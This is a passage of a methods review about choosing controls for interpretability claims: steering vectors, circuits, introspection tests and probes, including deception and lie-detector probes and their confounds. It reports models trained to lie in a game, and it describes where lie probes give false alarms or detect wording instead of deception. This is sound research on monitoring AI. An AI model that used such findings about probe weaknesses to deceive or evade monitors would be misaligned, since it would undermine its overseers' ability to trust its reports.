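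A safer control set would keep only the selected connections and match circuits on both faithfulness and their answers to new prompts, under more than one kind of replacement. Using several scores is only a partial safeguard. Among circuits from automated searches, Geng and colleagues found that the worse circuit did better on all three faithfulness scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). Better matching would still select circuits by their outputs, and as they acknowledge, a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism behind them.

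## What should a steering vector be compared with?

Random directions, like random circuits, are usually easy to beat, and beating them shows only that a steering vector works better than an arbitrary change to the model's activations. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that the vector works through the concept they built it from. That claim needs controls more similar to the vector.

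| Control | What it has in common with the vector | What the vector's advantage over it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | The prompts | The model would have behaved this way anyway |
| Random direction of equal length | The size of the push | Any push of this size would do |
| Direction from real activations or a dictionary of features | The size, and a link to something the model represents | Any direction the model uses would do |
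| Vector rebuilt with shuffled labels | The examples and the method | The examples would do without their labels |
| Random direction with equal effect on unrelated prompts | The amount of disruption | General disruption explains the change |
| Direction that changes the behaviour equally | The outcome | Nothing, because neither has an advantage, but their mechanisms and side effects can still differ |

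The unsteered model can be a sufficient comparison when almost no other vector would produce the outcome. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) built steering vectors from the change in a model's activations after training on a narrow topic. With the vector added, a model trained to love cats answered a request for a joke about a barista with "a cozy cat coffee". Adding a random vector is unlikely to make the model mention cats. A yes-or-no answer needs stronger controls, because almost any large vector can flip it.

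### Directions the model already uses

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to everything the model normally represents, and may have little effect for that reason alone. Directions from the model itself are a harder test. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used them to study methods for stopping models from leaking personal information. They trained three models on invented medical records, then trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the memorised text.

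By that measure alone, 17 of the 36 features looked successful. Lee and colleagues then added the requirements that the memorised text had to fall in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and that the feature had to have at least five times the effect of a random direction on both measures. Only one feature passed. They also tried 20 other features from the same dictionary, applying each at the same positions and with the same length as the chosen feature.

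| Case | Chosen feature compared with random directions | Dictionary directions that did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names, Llama, layer 16 | Much stronger | 0 of 20 |
| Names, Llama, layer 8 | Stronger | 14 of 20 |
| Names, Gemma, layer 20 | Weaker | 20 of 20 |

In the layer 8 case, the choice of control changed the conclusion. The chosen feature did better than ordinary random directions but worse than most of the other features.

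A follow-up experiment in the same paper used a comparison that could miss large effects. Lee and colleagues removed one candidate feature at a time and measured how much of the model's preference for the memorised text remained, then did the same with random directions. They counted a candidate as indistinguishable from random if the ratio of the two remainders was between 0.5 and 2, as it was for 146 of 150 candidates. For email addresses in Llama, removing a random direction lowered the preference only from 3.560 to 3.559, so a feature would have had to eliminate about half the preference to fall outside that range. The result shows that few candidates accounted for most of the preference on their own, but many could still have had a larger effect than a random direction. Comparing how much of the preference each removal eliminated would have been a better test.

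### Equal length is not equal dose

Even if two directions have the same length, one may disturb the model far more than the other. *SteerCheck* gives an approximation for small interventions. Suppose a researcher adds a direction *v* at strength *c*, and κ is the average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without steering on unrelated prompts. Then

κ ≈ ½ *c*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*,

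where *F*, the Fisher information, is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small push in each direction. The change in the behaviour score *s* is about *c* *v*ᵀ∇*s*, where ∇*s* is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Writing *c* in terms of κ gives

Δ*s* ≈ √(2κ) × *v*ᵀ∇*s* / √(*v*ᵀ*Fv*).

At a fixed κ, a direction scores well if it has a large effect on the behaviour relative to the disturbance it causes elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, the ranking of two directions, P and Q, reverses depending on what the researcher holds equal.

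| | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity of unrelated outputs, *v*ᵀ*Fv* | 1 | 0.01 |
| Effect on the behaviour per unit of length, *v*ᵀ∇*s* | 1 | 0.3 |
| Effect at length 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence at length 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Length needed for a KL divergence of 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Effect at a KL divergence of 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose a steering vector has more than three times the effect of a random direction at equal norm, but only a third of its effect at equal KL divergence. A norm-matched control would then make the steering vector look special when it is mostly more disruptive.

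The match holds only for the prompts on which the researcher measured the disturbance. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose steering strengths that protected accuracy on three benchmarks. One set of these strengths still lowered accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was not one of the three. Only 14 of the 56 drops were statistically clear.

### 960 directions at equal KL divergence

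*SteerCheck* applied KL matching to a vector intended to stop Qwen3-14B from deferring to a user's mistaken opinion. On 128 two-option questions, the vector shifted the difference between the two options' scores by an average of 4.23 towards the intended answer. The researchers generated 320 control directions in each of three ways and set each direction's strength so that its average KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They chose the strengths without looking at the behaviour.

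In the table, "cosine" means cosine similarity to the tested vector. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

| Control directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Stronger than the tested vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic (drawn uniformly from all directions) | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
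| From the eight dimensions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised (rebuilt after random swaps of the labels within pairs) | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The margin shrinks as the controls become more like the vector. The preregistered test required a *p*-value below 0.01 against each family. The vector passed against the first two families (*p* = 0.0094 after correction for three tests) but failed against the sign-randomised directions (*p* = 5/321 = 0.016). An earlier run with 100 directions per family could not have passed, because its lowest possible corrected *p*-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

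The four sign-randomised directions that beat the vector had cosines of between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. To see how shuffling can produce copies, suppose that each pair of examples gives a difference between two activations, and that all these differences lie along one line. Whatever signs the researcher assigns, the average also lies on that line. Unless it cancels to zero, rescaling turns it into either the original vector or its opposite. Real differences scatter, so the resemblance depends on how much of each difference lies along the average direction. If *d* is the difference for one pair and *u* is the average direction, scaled to length 1, then

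standard deviation of the cosine ≈ RMS(*d*·*u*) / RMS(‖*d*‖),

where RMS is the root mean square over pairs. The formula gives 0.61 for this vector. The measured value was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples does not make shuffled controls less similar to the vector. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation in simulations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

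The test is still valid despite the near-copies. If the labels made no difference, the real vector would be one more random assignment of signs and would rank in the top five of 321 only 1.6% of the time. Its top-five rank is therefore fairly good evidence that the labels matter, even though it misses the strict threshold. But the test has little power to distinguish the vector from similar directions.

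*SteerCheck* also grouped all 960 directions by cosine and averaged their effects.

| Cosine with the tested vector | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect, as a share of the vector's | −80% | 29% | 54% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

The effect rises quickly with a direction's cosine similarity to the steering vector, then levels off. The variety of successful controls therefore depends on how success is defined. If a control must match the vector's full effect, almost all that qualify are near-copies of the vector. Finding that these controls all lower the same feature reveals little about other routes to the outcome, because they are almost the same intervention. If half the effect is enough, many directions with a cosine of only 0.1 or 0.3 qualify. Researchers using successful directions as outcome-conditioned controls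 should report their cosines and probably exclude those above a set limit.

The relation between cosine and effect comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the researchers worked it out after seeing the results. The groups also mix the three kinds of control, which differ in more than cosine.

The full test also had a second requirement, about the prompts on which each vector did worst, and the tested vector failed it against every family. In a later experiment, vectors for continuing English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen and a DeepSeek model, and a vector for less toxic text passed it in the DeepSeek model but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held up in a check that allowed slight departures from the assumption that the labels within each pair are interchangeable.

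### Effects that survive KL matching

*How Far Can You Steer?* is a broader study with fewer controls per vector. It tested 109 settings across four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with 20 directions of each kind per setting. The vectors shifted probability by 0.124 on average. The figures below pool the four models.

| Control | Average effect of the controls | Settings where the vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls |
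| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Random, equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84.4% |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 72.5% |

With 20 controls, beating the 97.5th percentile means beating at least 19 of them. Most effects remain after KL matching, which supports the claim that general disruption doesn't explain them. The match was looser than in *SteerCheck* because it covered only the next token on 48 prompts, and the search found no matching strength for 18% of the attempts in Mistral.

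The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they appear because a shuffled vector is as likely to point away from the real one as towards it, so strong effects in opposite directions cancel. In the last column, which avoids this problem, the shuffled controls are the hardest to beat, as they were in *SteerCheck*. In Llama 3.1, the real vector beat their 97.5th percentile in only 53% of settings. If these controls resemble their vectors as closely as those in *SteerCheck* did, about 5 in every 20 have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, and about 1 in 20 has a cosine of at least 0.9. Some vectors may therefore have failed because a control was almost the same vector.

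### Matching on the behaviour itself

A researcher who matches the controls to the steering vector on unrelated prompts can still test whether the vector and the controls differ in their effect on the behaviour. If the researcher instead adjusts the controls until they change the behaviour as much as the vector does, any remaining difference must be in something else, such as the mechanism or the side effects.

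Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), who also wrote SteerCheck, used both kinds of matching in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*. They compared dense steering, which uses a single direction, with sparse interventions, which switch off a selected set of autoencoder features. They tested the claim that sparse interventions are more precise, meaning that they change behaviour more for the same amount of internal change. The outcome was compliance with harmful requests that the model had refused before the intervention. They counted a response as compliance only if a safety classifier labelled it unsafe and the text was coherent.

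Luo and colleagues first compared pairs of interventions on Gemma-2-9B that they had chosen to have similar effects. The sparse and dense versions differed by 1.5, 0.2 and −1.0 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically clear. Because the pairs were matched, this is weak evidence about which method is stronger. The side effects are more informative. In the pair matched at about 15% compliance, the model scored 0.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 2.0 points higher on GSM8K with the sparse intervention than with the dense one. At about 20% compliance, it scored 2.2 and 4.7 points lower with the sparse intervention. The sparse method's side effects therefore seem to grow faster with strength, although the paper gives no intervals for these differences.

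They then matched the two methods on the size of the internal change, measured relative to the activation's length, and the sparse method looked clearly better. But the sparse method had changed only layer 20, while the dense method had changed every layer, so its change was spread thinly across the model. Restricting dense steering to layer 20 reversed the result. The table gives the sparse method's compliance rate minus the dense method's, in percentage points.

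| Relative size of the change | Dense steering at every layer | Dense steering at layer 20 | Dense steering at layer 20, using only directions available to the sparse method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

Every difference except −0.6 is statistically clear. The sparse method appeared precise on this model because of the choice of baseline. It also led by 30 to 38 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by a large margin in Gemma-2-27B, but in those models Luo and colleagues compared it only with dense steering at every layer, so those leads could shrink or reverse too. Even the comparison at layer 20 matches size rather than KL divergence, so the two methods may still have disturbed the model by different amounts.

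Whether two interventions match on behaviour also depends on how the researcher measures it. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, the safety classifier measured similar compliance rates for one sparse intervention (47.7%) and dense steering (42.3%). A second classifier, which checks whether the response does what the request asked, measured 0.8% and 36.3%.

This kind of matching suits questions about mechanism. In the earlier example of 1,000 random directions, a researcher could strengthen each direction until the answer flips, then check whether feature F falls. However, some of the strengthened directions may flip the answer through wrong-mechanism success, which would make F look less important than it is.

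### Directions that also produce the behaviour

Random directions that succeed may be nearly identical to the steering vector, but a deliberate search can find successful directions that are much less similar to it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for a task in which a model classifies a behaviour in a given setting as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then changed which letter stood for which answer, but kept the same vectors. After this change, the vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now means "expected" if it carries the meaning, but should still favour C if it carries the letter.

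With the original letters, steering shifted the model's preference by 4.63. Across the five other assignments, the shift was between 3.00 and 4.13 towards the original letter and between −0.97 and 2.18 towards the original meaning. The vectors therefore mostly encoded the letter. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random directions of equal length, so a norm-matched control wouldn't have revealed this.

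They also used gradients to build a vector of the same length, pointing in the direction that raises the model's preference between letters fastest. It moved the model towards the original letter by 0.417 on a probability scale, compared with 0.215 for the steering vector, so the steering vector is not special by this measure. The average cosine between the two vectors was only 0.33, but they overlap in a small part of the space that strongly affects the choice of letter. The steering vector's component there makes up 15.4% of its squared length and keeps 96.3% of its effect, while the rest keeps 1.0%. The gradient vector has a cosine of 0.85 with that component, so both vectors seem to work through a shared pathway.

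The vectors followed the meaning more than the letter on a set of moral judgements. On a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, they followed the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen.

*SteerCheck* includes a similar test of what its vectors control. For each of 64 facts, the researchers wrote one prompt where the user is wrong and one where the user is right, and they scored two models in two ways. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result most studies would report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector may simply make the model disagree with the user. The exception was Qwen scored on complete answer options.

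The results differed for free-text answers. According to human raters, steering DeepSeek raised the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without clearly lowering it when the user was right, while steering Qwen made almost no difference. Comparing a vector with random directions, however well matched, can't establish what the vector controls, because it shows only whether the vector's effect is unusual.

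### Noticing an intervention or noticing damage

In introspection tests, researchers alter a model's activations and ask the model whether anything has changed. The outcome, a correct report, might occur because the model identified the particular change or only because it detected a disruption to its processing. A norm-matched random direction usually disrupts processing less than a meaningful one, so a model that detects only disruption would still report the meaningful direction more often.

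Ferrara therefore proposes matching the random directions on disruption instead (impact matching) and adds two other comparisons. Sham runs alter nothing, so they expose a model that always reports an intervention. A separate copy of the model reads only the visible text, which shows how much can be inferred from the output alone. Across more than 78,000 measurements, none of the eight models distinguished interventions from shams better than chance (pooled AUC 0.5007).

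The impact-matched control was the hardest to build. Ferrara matched the impact in one model, overshot it in a second, and used random directions of a fixed length in the other six. Imperfect matching doesn't weaken the negative result, because if a model can't distinguish an intervention from no intervention, there is no success to attribute to damage. But it would matter for a positive result. Ferrara trained a version of Qwen to report interventions, and it correctly classified 100 interventions and 100 shams. Comparison with shams alone can't show whether it detected specific directions or only a disturbance.

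When matching runs, Ferrara avoids sorting them by how much the output changed. The intervention causes that change, so selecting on it could reintroduce the biases of conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Setting the strength in advance, on separate prompts, avoids this problem.

### Random directions are not always neutral

A random direction can move the behaviour consistently one way, although researchers often treat it as having no effect. In *SteerCheck*, isotropic directions matched to the tested vector on KL divergence had an average cosine of almost exactly zero with it, yet their average effect was 1.12, or 26.5% of the vector's 4.23. A comparison with no steering would attribute the full 4.23 to the vector, including the part that an arbitrary direction also produces.

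One possible reason is that disruption weakens whatever preference the model already has. If the model prefers the deferential answer by 6 points and a disruption shrinks that preference by a fifth, the score moves 1.2 points towards the other answer, whichever direction caused the disruption. This effect would largely cancel out in *How Far Can You Steer?*, which averages over steering towards and away from each behaviour, so that a constant push counts as a gain in one case and a loss in the other.

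A biased control can also change which result looks stronger. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered a model to write stories with more or fewer social events, such as changes in a relationship. At the second-highest strength, one direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points and its opposite lowered it by 24, so steering seems better at lowering the share. But the random direction lowered the share too. If it did so by, say, 7 points, the effects relative to it would be about +24 and −17, and steering would seem better at raising the share. With only one random direction, it is hard to tell whether that direction or the unsteered model is the better baseline.

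Reversing the tested vector is a useful additional control because it keeps the length exactly the same and, for small interventions, keeps the KL divergence approximately the same. In *SteerCheck*, reversing the vector changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90, which general disruption can't explain. In a pilot for *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, strong steering of a Gemma model lowered the share of social events in both directions and made much of the text incoherent, which suggests general disruption.

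Random controls can have little effect on the target behaviour and still harm something else. When Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 random features in Gemma-2-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by only 1.5 percentage points, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70% to 38%. Switching off 1,600 selected features left accuracy at 66%. The unaltered model is the better baseline for side effects, because comparison with the random features makes switching off the selected ones look harmless.

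### Prompts that move the opposite way

All these comparisons use averages over prompts. Suppose a vector raises a model's preference for an answer by 3 points on 60 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on 40. The average effect is +1, the same as for a vector that raises the preference by 1 point on every prompt. Both vectors might have a larger average effect than every random direction, even though only the second raises the preference reliably.

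Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that such variation is common. They tested Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models on 40 datasets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each prompt, they applied the vector at seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer. In several datasets, almost half the prompts had negative slopes, meaning that increasing the vector's strength made the model favour the target answer less.

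Part of the variation came from the format. A vector might work better when the target answer was option A than when it was option B, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when building the vectors. The favoured letter differed between datasets, and in many datasets the format explained only a small part of the variation.

The problem also occurs outside work on steering vectors. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature that seemed important for the Mary and John task on average over all prompts, but was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. It also warns that trying many ways of splitting the prompts until one explains the variance is a form of *p*-hacking, so any such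 split needs testing on new prompts.

Studying only the prompts that a vector flipped hides how the vector's effect varies across prompts. The prompts that the vector pushes the other way belong to a different principal stratum, and a mechanism found in the flipped prompts may not apply to them.

The second requirement in the *SteerCheck* test compares the vector with its controls on the worst-affected prompts as well as on average. The average effect was +4.23, but the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so at least seven prompts moved the wrong way by that much or more. On this measure, the vector did no better than any of the three families of controls, although the researchers did not establish how large a difference the test could detect. The share of prompts that move the wrong way should also be compared with a control. A random direction with no consistent effect would move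 about half the prompts each way, so a vector that moves almost half of them the wrong way is barely more consistent, even if its average effect is much larger.

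## Does a probe detect the mechanism or only the outcome?

The steering vectors that Gao and colleagues tested mostly carried the answer letter rather than the answer's meaning, because the two had coincided in the examples used to build them. A probe can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on 100 lies, all of them false statements, and 100 honest replies, all of them true. A probe that detects only falsehood will separate the two groups with an AUROC of 1. If the researcher then compares the lies with 100 honest mistakes, every statement is false and the same probe scores 0.5, which is chance. The honest mistakes are outcome-conditioned controls because they have the same outcome as the lies, a false statement, but a different cause.

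Testing the probe on new examples of the original kind would not reveal the problem, because falsehood and lying coincide in those examples too. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the general point that a probe's accuracy can't show whether the probe relies on the intended concept or on something correlated with it.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates mechanism from outcome. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip when reporting to a rival.

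| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the labels for "truth" and "required answer" are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the labels are opposites, which means that for any such probe

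AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

One Gemma model, trained with rewards to play the game, lied on every rival trial. At its last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, perhaps only as a copy of the bit in the prompt. A researcher who had only the first probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

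The labels don't determine which property a probe picks up. On one version of the prompt for a Llama model, two probes were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 for the truth on the same rival trials. They differed only in that one came from that version's ally trials and the other from the ally trials of a reference prompt.

### What control tasks rule out

The best-known check on probes addresses a different worry, which is that a probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes them, give each word type a random label. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorising the labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

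selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task.

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task has a selectivity of 2 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored almost 100% with the real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones, so memorisation can't explain their success.

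With the 100 lies and 100 true replies, high selectivity would not show whether a probe detects lying or only falsehood. Random labels are unrelated to both, so a probe that detects only falsehood would be just as selective as one that detects lying. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model has seen benchmark questions before, therefore adds another control, the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. This control accounts for wording and format, but not for a difference that exists only inside the model, such as the answer it is about to give.

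### The same words for different reasons

A stricter approach holds the output fixed. Researchers have done this in several ways, but each leaves something else a probe could detect.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What a probe could detect instead of lying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lies and true statements | Often nothing | Falsehood, wording or the instruction to lie |
| The same sentence after an honest and a deceptive instruction | The words | The instruction |
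| True and false answers after the same persona prompt | The prompt | How likely the answer is, or whether it obeys the prompt |
| A lie and an actor's recital of the same line | The words | The acting instructions |
| A false "I do not know" and a true one | The words | The question's topic or difficulty |

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used the comparison in the last row. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though other tests show that it knows. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether the reply is a denial detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

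To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They tested persona directions, which are differences between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. As a baseline, they scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies and used the middle 95% of the scores as the range. On Llama and Qwen, the three main persona directions scored inside that range. On Gemma they reached only its edge, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it. On lies about knowledge, these directions had mostly detected the wording of a denial.

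Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction for knowledge itself. They used another language model to help write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denials after every question and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. On two of the four models, this direction separated the lies from honest denials in the same words. It did so only by a small margin on the third model and failed on the fourth.

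The answerable and unanswerable questions still differ, and a classifier that saw only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time. On a second, more closely matched set of questions, it was right 86% of the time, and the direction built from that set met all 11 criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. It may not be possible to remove every difference, since a question nobody can answer has to be about something obscure.

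The comparison in the table's second row leads to a similar dispute. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on unfinished sentences such as "The blue whale is the...", each preceded by an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. Changes in the sentences' subject and structure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the paper interprets such probes as detecting deceptive intent rather than content. But the two groups differ only in the instruction, so the probes could instead be detecting the instruction itself.

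### False statements that are not lies

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing every deception probe on statements that are false but not deceptive. They tested two probes this way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both on the same Llama model, one on honest and deceptive instructions and the other on role-played lies. All the test replies were harmless, so any reply the probes flagged was a false positive.

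| Kind of reply | False positives |
| --- | --- |
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, an actor's recital | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| An alien visitor's beliefs, a paraphrase or a translation of a lie | Under 36% for both probes |

In the recitals, which are the most informative cases, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and repeats a line from the original dataset of lies, such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". Both probes usually still classified the line as a lie.

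The low rates may partly reflect replies that passed because they contained nothing false. In the paper's own example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The high rates may also be somewhat inflated by the probe's threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the original study's released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, and a stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms. Comparing the scores of lies and recitals directly would remove the dependence on a threshold.

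The definition of a lie determines which replies belong in the control set. Cooney and colleagues require the model to believe the opposite of what it says, so a sincere error doesn't count. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) criticizes most earlier work for conflating such errors with intentional deception. Gupta and colleagues treat a false statement made in character as honest. But von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count it as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self, because the user receives the same misinformation either way. A false claim about the body from a model playing a medieval physician could therefore be a control in one study and a positive example in another.

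von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers that models gave as ordinary assistants and false ones that they gave as characters such as flat-earthers. A probe can sort these by detecting the character prompt, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt. In a separate compliance test, the correct answer disobeyed a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking correct answers above wrong ones in Llama.

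| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including some where the instructions demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

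Sharing the prompt removes a clue and can also mislead a probe. A true answer from a flat-earther is unlikely and disobeys the prompt, so a probe that relies on likelihood or compliance can score below 0.5. The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They designed its training data to break the link between truth and compliance, so its perfect score on the compliance test is expected, and the 0.976 is better evidence. On one Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests but scored 0.171 with the shared character prompt, so some confounds remain unidentified.

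### The answer the model already favours

A probe for correctness faces the same problem, because a model usually favours the correct answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, separate the two. They define an answer's basin as all the continuations that lead to it, and its mass as

*m*(*a*) = total probability of all continuations that give answer *a*.

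They trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones, always labelling the correct answer as positive. They trained some probes on aligned pairs, where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and others on conflict pairs, where it strongly favoured the wrong one. Each probe then picked answers to the same new questions. The baseline picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

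The aligned probe beat the baseline and the conflict probe fell below it in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The labels meant the same thing in both conditions, so the probes must have depended heavily on which answer the model favoured. But a probe that falls below the baseline does not necessarily prefer wrong answers. In a further test on 188 school maths problems, the aligned probe picked a correct solution 78.7% of the time and the conflict probe did so 70.7% of the time.

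Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to predict which of the two the model favoured. The table shows how often these probes picked the correct answer on four-option science questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Log-probability baseline | Probe trained on wrong answers only | Probe trained on pairs with a large gap in mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
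| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |

A probe that only finds the favoured answer can look like a good detector of correctness, because the favoured answer is usually right.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the probe detects what the model believes. When a model favours a wrong answer, it may well represent that answer as true, so a probe that detected belief would also err on conflict pairs. Testing the probe on lies can separate what the model believes from the answer it is about to give, because the two differ when the model lies.

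An easy first test of a probe that predicts errors is to compare it with the model's own output. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) subtracts the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from the probe's, using the half of the items on which the model is most confident. On datasets where confident answers were right 74% to 83% of the time, a probe could add little. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), small models wrote conclusions to arguments, and ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the activations did (0.947 against 0.818 on the strictest labels). The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. Four simple measures of the problem's difficulty also beat every probe applied before the answer began.

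### Reading after the model has decided

The layer matters too, because once a model's answer is determined, later activations contain the decision as well as the reasons for it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes how this produced a false finding in a patching study of refusals. One kind of patch added harmful content to a request and another removed it. An asymmetry score was positive when adding the content affected refusal more than removing it did.

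| | Layer 16 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | +0.82 | −0.28 |
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.54 |
| Difference (from unrounded scores) | 1.03 | 0.26 |

At layer 16, Llama seemed unusual in that its refusals were easy to trigger and hard to undo. But removing the harmful content had a clear effect in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 and almost none at layer 16, so whether it would refuse was already settled by then. At layer 12, before the outcome was settled in either model, the apparent asymmetry disappeared. A smaller difference between the models may remain, since Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the 0.26. The evidence also comes from two models in one research programme.

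Probes show a similar pattern in the game with allies and rivals. In the models whose ally-trained probes ended up reversed, Jayabahu found that probes trained the same way at earlier layers perfectly ranked the rival trials by the truth. The reversal appeared only in later layers, closer to the answer, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed the correct ranking at earlier layers.

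Reblitz-Richardson recommends finding the layer at which interventions stop changing the decision, then stating every result relative to that layer. For a probe, this means repeating the comparison before that layer. But a probe near the input may only be detecting a word in the prompt. The decision can also come earlier than expected. Cox and colleagues trained probes that could often predict a model's final yes or no before it had written any of its reasoning.

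### Thirty-five leaked answers

The same design works for detectors that don't use activations. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) investigates whether a model worked out a correct answer or found it leaked in a document. In one experiment, a Llama model answered 135 questions under three conditions by searching a collection of documents.

| Documents | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
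| Unaltered | 55 |
| One contains a planted sentence that states the answer | 85 |
| The same sentence states a wrong answer | 52 |

The model had failed 80 questions with the unaltered documents, and it answered 35 of these correctly once the answer was available. Luo and Peng compared these 35 leaked successes with the 55 earned ones. Every case ends in a correct answer, so a detector can't do well by detecting correctness.

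Their detector looks for a single document that covers both the question and the answer. For each document the model saw, it computes

(share of the question's words in the document) × (share of the answer's words in the document),

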